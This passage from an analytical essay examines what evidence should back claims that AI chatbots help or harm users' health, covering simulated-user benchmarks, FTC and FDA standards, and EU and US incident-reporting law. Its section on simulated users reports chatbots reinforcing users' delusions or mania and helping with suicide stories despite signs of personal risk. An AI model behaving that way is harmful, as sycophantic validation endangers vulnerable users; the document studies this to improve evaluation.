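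Small trials are also likely to miss rare benefits. If a chatbot talks one user in 10,000 out of suicide, a trial of 981 people will almost certainly fail to show it. It is therefore unfair for a company to dismiss reports of harm, or for its critics to dismiss reports of rescues, because a small trial found none.

Trials are also too short and too mild to reproduce the worst cases. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the month. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was more than a million words long. Cheng and colleagues chose minor conflicts to avoid distressing their participants. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people at random to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

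This helps to explain why so much remains unknown. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), Diel, Torous and colleagues acknowledge in their review that it is still unclear how often sycophancy, bias and invented information occur and how they affect users.

### Simulated users

Researchers can test dangerous conversations safely by using simulated users instead of real people. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published the results of more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. AI models played these users, who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Other AI models scored the replies for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

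GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of these conversations, while the newest models did so in 2 to 36 per cent. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often. They still had some weaknesses when a request looked like an ordinary writing task. For example, they would help with a story about suicide even when details suggested that the user was writing about their own.

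Simulation makes such comparisons fairer because Transluce could give every model the same users, whereas real users of an older and a newer model differ in many ways. OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised information about real conversations, which helped make the simulated ones more realistic. But Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so a rate of 36 per cent doesn't mean that a model reinforces more than a third of its real users' delusions. Transluce also had to test the older models through the developer interface because the companies no longer offered them in their apps, where the models may have behaved differently.

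Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. This is compatible with Transluce's finding, since referrals could have become much more common and still be missing from many conversations that need them.

Most tests of this kind concentrate on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of tests, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. These topics are closer to how most people use a chatbot, and testing them could show whether a model that handles crises well gives poor advice about a marriage. Like Transluce's evaluation, MentalHealthBench grades the model's replies.

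*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, measures how chatbots behave in simulated conversations, so the "impact on humans" in its title is an inference. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models tested showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They did worst at supporting users' own learning. A chatbot that does a pupil's homework for her may well leave her knowing less, but the benchmark doesn't test what she has learned.

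The Oxford-led medical trial gives a reason to be careful with that inference, because neither standard benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the problems that arose with real people. A simulated patient will reliably mention an important symptom if its instructions include it, but a real patient may think it too trivial or embarrassing to bring up. People in a mental health crisis have even more reasons to hold something back, and they can also close the app before the chatbot gives them the helpline number.

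## What evidence a claim of benefit should need

Few of AI developers' claims about the benefits of their chatbots are based on trials. American regulators decided long ago how much evidence advertisers and drug companies need for similar claims. Their rules are a useful starting point, although they cover only some of the claims AI developers make.

### Testimonials in advertisements

The FTC lets companies quote satisfied customers but does not accept the quotations as proof. Under its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a company that advertises a customer's praise is also claiming that the product works, and it needs the same evidence as if it had made the claim without quoting anyone. The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* tells sellers of health products and apps that customers' experiences and customer surveys are "never sufficient"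 to support a claim about a product's effects.

In one of the staff's examples, customers of a sleep app report that their insomnia went away in less than a week. The seller still needs scientific evidence that the app treats insomnia, and the staff generally expect randomised trials for health benefits. In another example, more than 75 per cent of customers in a survey noticed a better memory after taking a supplement. The survey isn't sufficient evidence either, because it only adds up anecdotes. A company can't fill the gap by quoting an expert who relied on the same kind of anecdotes. If a doctor calls a drug safe and effective after reading only letters from satisfied customers, the endorsement is likely to be deceptive, according to another example from the FTC (2025).

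Advertisements can also mislead people about how common a result is. If a woman in an advertisement says she lost 50 pounds, readers will expect to lose about as much, so the company should state how much customers generally lose. Adding "Results not typical" is not enough, because when the FTC tested advertisements with that line, people still took the results as typical.

One of the FTC's examples shows survivorship bias. A diet company truthfully states that people who stay on its programme for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who join stay that long. The FTC considers the statement inadequate because it doesn't show what people who join can expect. If the other four-fifths lost 5 pounds each, the average for everyone who joined would be 11 pounds. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it advertised how much better its six-month users felt.

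In another example, a building contractor praises a paint and the manufacturer then changes the formula. The manufacturer must ask whether the contractor still stands by the endorsement before using it again. OpenAI published Jason Aten's story in 2026, but his conversation took place in May 2025, and the company had replaced ChatGPT's default model in between. Aten can't say whether the new model would have given him the same advice, though OpenAI could find out by sending it his messages.

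These documents have less legal force than a statute. The endorsement guides interpret the law against deceptive practices, and the health guidance is only staff advice. *Misguided*, a critique by lawyers, argues that the staff are trying to raise the standard of proof after courts rejected earlier attempts. The staff do make an exception for good observational studies if trials aren't feasible and experts in the field consider such studies an adequate substitute.

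### Statements the rules may not reach

In another of the FTC's examples, a dog owner posts that a new food has made their dog's fur softer. The owner has no connection with the manufacturer, so the post is not an endorsement. If the owner instead submits a review to the manufacturer's website and the manufacturer features it on the homepage, the review becomes an endorsement. By this reasoning, the woman who wrote on X that ChatGPT had found the cause of her mother's cough did not need a trial to support her post. OpenAI probably needs evidence for the claims in its article about Aten, because it chose his story and published it on its website.

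FTC staff count press interviews and social media posts as advertising when they promote a product. Replika's founder may therefore have needed evidence for what she said on podcasts about preventing suicide, even though the study she cited was not an advertisement.

Policy reports are harder to classify. The staff ask whether a company created or is using a publication specifically to promote its product. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* makes ChatGPT look good, but OpenAI could argue that the report's purpose is to influence health policy. If that argument succeeded, OpenAI could credit ChatGPT with "better health outcomes" in the report without evidence, but it would still need evidence to do so in an advertisement.

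Advertising law also doesn't cover what a company's staff tell one another. An executive can use a thank-you letter to persuade colleagues that a feature saves lives. Nor did the law require OpenAI to have evidence of benefit before it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, because launching a product is not the same as making a claim about it.

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, depending largely on what the company says the product is for. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* says that claiming a product helps treat an anxiety disorder would bring it under the device rules. A company can therefore probably avoid those rules by offering companionship instead of treatment, even if many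 of its users are depressed. In November 2025 an FDA committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for major depression, as TechInformed reported. As of May 2026 the agency had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### What the FDA requires of a drug

The FDA requires proof that a drug works before a company can sell it. In 1962 Congress let the agency require "substantial evidence", and the agency interpreted this as two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. The FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) defines such trials, which are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Researchers need a written plan, a comparison group, a fair way of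 assigning patients to groups (ordinarily randomisation) and reliable measures of the outcome. The agency does not consider isolated case reports.

The rule lets researchers compare patients with past cases instead of a current control group if the disease kills predictably or if the effect is obvious, as with a general anaesthetic. A trial is unnecessary for the bead in the child's nostril for much the same reason.

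The FDA has recently become more flexible. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). Under draft guidance released in June, confirmatory evidence could come from similar drugs, knowledge of how the drug works or records of how the disease usually progresses, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft also warns that the usual test of statistical significance may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before it was tested.

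That warning matters for companies that test many small changes to a chatbot. Suppose a company runs trials of 1,000 features to see whether they improve users' well-being, and only 10 do. If each trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, about 8 of the 10 will pass. At the usual threshold, 2.5 per cent of the useless features will also pass by chance, which is about 25 of the other 990. About three-quarters of the features that passed would therefore do nothing. If 500 of the 1,000 features improved well-being, only about 3 per cent of those that passed would do nothing.

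### Which evidence supports which claim

The drug standard would be excessive for a company that only wants to say its chatbot once helped someone. The table lists four claims, the least evidence that would support each, and a statement by a developer that makes or implies each claim.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Developer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| It can help | One well-documented case with no other plausible explanation, or a controlled experiment in which it helped | Kevin Weil of OpenAI called the dog Rosie's cancer vaccine "a glimpse of the future" |
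| It helped this person | The chat log, proof that the person acted on it, and good evidence of what they would otherwise have done | OpenAI's headline *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* |
| It helps users on average | A randomised comparison with what people would otherwise use, counting everyone who started and lasting as long as the claimed benefit | OpenAI credited ChatGPT with supporting patients and providers "for better health outcomes" |
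| Its benefits outweigh its harms | Evidence of average benefit, follow-up of enough people to detect rare injuries, evidence on people other than users, and a stated way of weighing one outcome against another | Sam Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" as it began to relax restrictions |

Rosie's case supports Weil if he meant that AI can help an amateur get a personalised vaccine made, but not if he meant that the vaccine worked.

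OpenAI claims less in its headline about Aten than he does when he says ChatGPT saved his life. His chat log could show that ChatGPT listed heart failure before any doctor did, which would support most of the headline.

Relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions made sense only if the total benefit to the people who would gain outweighed the total harm to the people it would hurt. The decision therefore depended on a judgement about net impact, even though Altman did not say that ChatGPT does more good than harm.

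### Collecting better evidence

Developers and researchers could collect much of the missing evidence. Mengesha and colleagues want more systematic reporting of incidents and a standard way of turning reports into answerable questions. They would specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. "Are chatbots bad for teenagers?" might become "Among American teenagers who talk to a chatbot every day, how many go to hospital after self-harm each year?" They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 100. They point out that some harms are too private or diffuse for people to report, so researchers also need surveys and the companies' own data. A full analysis would subtract any harm that the chatbot prevented. The same format would work for benefits. For instance, researchers could count how many users with chest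 pain get to hospital within an hour.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* calls for researchers to follow people forward in time and relate their outcomes to model releases and updates. One way to do this is a prospective registry, which enrols people before anyone knows how they will fare. A company could invite 10,000 randomly chosen new users to take part. After one, six and twelve months, it would contact everyone who agreed, whether or not they still used the chatbot. Each participant could name a relative to answer for them if they died or became too ill to respond. FTC staff similarly expect researchers running health trials to analyse everyone who started, including those who dropped out.

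Even a registry of 10,000 people would contain only about one case of an injury that affects one user in 10,000. To study injuries that rare, researchers would have to link usage records to hospital and death records for far more people, as the CDC does for vaccines. The linked data would be very sensitive. An independent body could do the matching and give the company only totals, but users would still need to trust that body. Those who refused might also differ from those who agreed.

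A company could also release a new feature to a random half of users now and to the other half three months later, then compare how the two halves fared in between. This would be fairer than comparing people before and after a launch, since everyone's mood may change with the season. A staggered release of a new model is less informative because the other half would still have the old model, as in any A/B test.

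Researchers can make a study more trustworthy by publicly registering the outcomes they will measure before it begins. The FTC's staff consider this accepted practice in trials and illustrate what can go wrong without it with an example in which a company tests a brain-stimulation device for depression on eight measures, and patients improve significantly on one. If the device did nothing and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one such result at the 5 per cent level would be about 34 per cent. Registration would also show outsiders which studies a company had started but never published.

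Independent researchers need better access to ordinary conversations. Moore and colleagues relied on volunteered logs and excluded those that were not in English or were hard to process. They have released their 28 codes and the software that applies them, so someone with a random sample of conversations could check whether sycophancy is really more common when users are deluded. Anthropic's pilot with outside research groups shows that a company can provide such access. But if the company alone decides who gets it, critics will reasonably ask whom it turned down.

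### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 73, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report to national authorities. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

The reporting duty in Article 73 was set to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments took effect six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. These rules are in the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a later chapter, and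 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives the original date. But the third chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

General chatbots are more likely to fall under Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to mental or physical health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A reasonable suspicion that the AI caused a death is enough to require a report.

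These duties alone will not produce a usable public record. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has to combine or publish them. Companies also can't report deaths they don't know about.

American state laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline from 2027. Both laws are mainly about catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A developer whose chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides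 would probably not have to report any of them under either law.

Another California law, SB 243, deals more directly with the harms that users and families describe. As passed in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those counts will not show how many of the referred users survived.

### Should harm need less proof than benefit?

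The FDA accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. A drug study without a control group can't by itself establish that the drug works, but it may provide "valuable data regarding safety". Some people would treat chatbots the same way, because an early warning has little downside and a death is irreversible. Others reply that withholding a helpful chatbot also leads to deaths, and that models change too fast for trials to keep up.

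Whether a warning is cheap depends on what people do about it. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is harmful. Let *L* be the harm that a company would prevent by acting if the feature is harmful, and *C* the benefit that it would give up by acting if the feature is harmless. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a company receives reports that very long conversations make some users ill. A reminder to take a break does little damage even if the reports are wrong. If *L* is 99 times *C* for the reminder, the company should add it once the probability of harm exceeds 1 per cent. Cutting everyone off after an hour would take away something that many people value. If *L* and *C* are equal for the cut-off, the company should wait until harm is more likely than not. A few credible letters may justify the reminder but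 would rarely justify the cut-off.

The same reasoning applies to benefits. A company can sensibly add a button that calls a crisis line without waiting for a trial, because the button would do little damage if it turned out to be useless. The proof needed depends on how much damage a mistake would do, so a claim of harm needs less proof only when acting on it would do little damage if the claim were wrong.

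The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason for caution when caution means only a short delay. If a company launches a new voice a month late, users lose a month of a pleasant feature. But if a chatbot prevents suicides, some people may die during the delay, and those deaths are irreversible too. Still, many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Data can't settle that moral question, but people on both sides can agree to fix replies that encourage suicide, because that can be done without taking the chatbot away from anyone.

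The claim that withholding a chatbot causes deaths depends on the chatbot preventing them, which the company often has yet to prove. Still, an unproven benefit should not count as zero. If a chatbot has a one in four chance of preventing 100 deaths a year, and otherwise prevents none, withholding it for a year results in 25 more deaths on average. Unproven harm counts in the same way. If the chatbot also has a one in four chance of causing 200 deaths a year, withholding it for a year prevents 50 deaths on average. Both figures are smaller if users would switch to a rival chatbot.

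Regulators take seriously the harm that delay can cause. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA, in its draft, recognises that a second trial may be unethical when the first shows a large fall in deaths. The FTC's staff weigh the cost of research against the value of telling people something true, so that requiring expensive proof doesn't keep useful information from them.

Much of the disagreement disappears once people separate selling a chatbot from making claims about it. A company can offer its chatbot to everyone without claiming that it prevents suicide. Requiring a trial before the company makes that claim would not deprive anyone of the chatbot, although some people who would have benefited may never hear of it. Similarly, critics can publish a chatbot's dangerous reply without a trial, but they need a comparison before claiming that chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

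Trials lag behind models, as METR's first trial of programmers did. Applied literally, the FDA's requirement that a company standardise its drug before testing it would rule out trials of any chatbot that changes every month. But a company with a billion users can recruit participants quickly. If a model is the default for six months, a four-week trial that starts on launch day could finish while people are still using it, though a study of how users are doing a year later could not.

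Developers will have to rely partly on results from earlier versions to judge long-term effects. Under the FDA's draft, evidence from similar drugs can support a trial, and a developer could likewise test whether a new model responds to users the same way as the one in the trial. Such evidence is weaker for chatbots than for drugs, because simulated conversations did not predict the mistakes real people made in the Oxford-led medical trial.

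The lag also affects evidence of harm, since many people who told the Human Line Project they had been harmed had used models that are no longer available. If a company may dismiss an old trial because its chatbot has improved, it may dismiss old injuries for the same reason, and nobody could ever have evidence against the current version. It would be better if companies and critics named the version their evidence is about and gave a reason to think the current one is similar.
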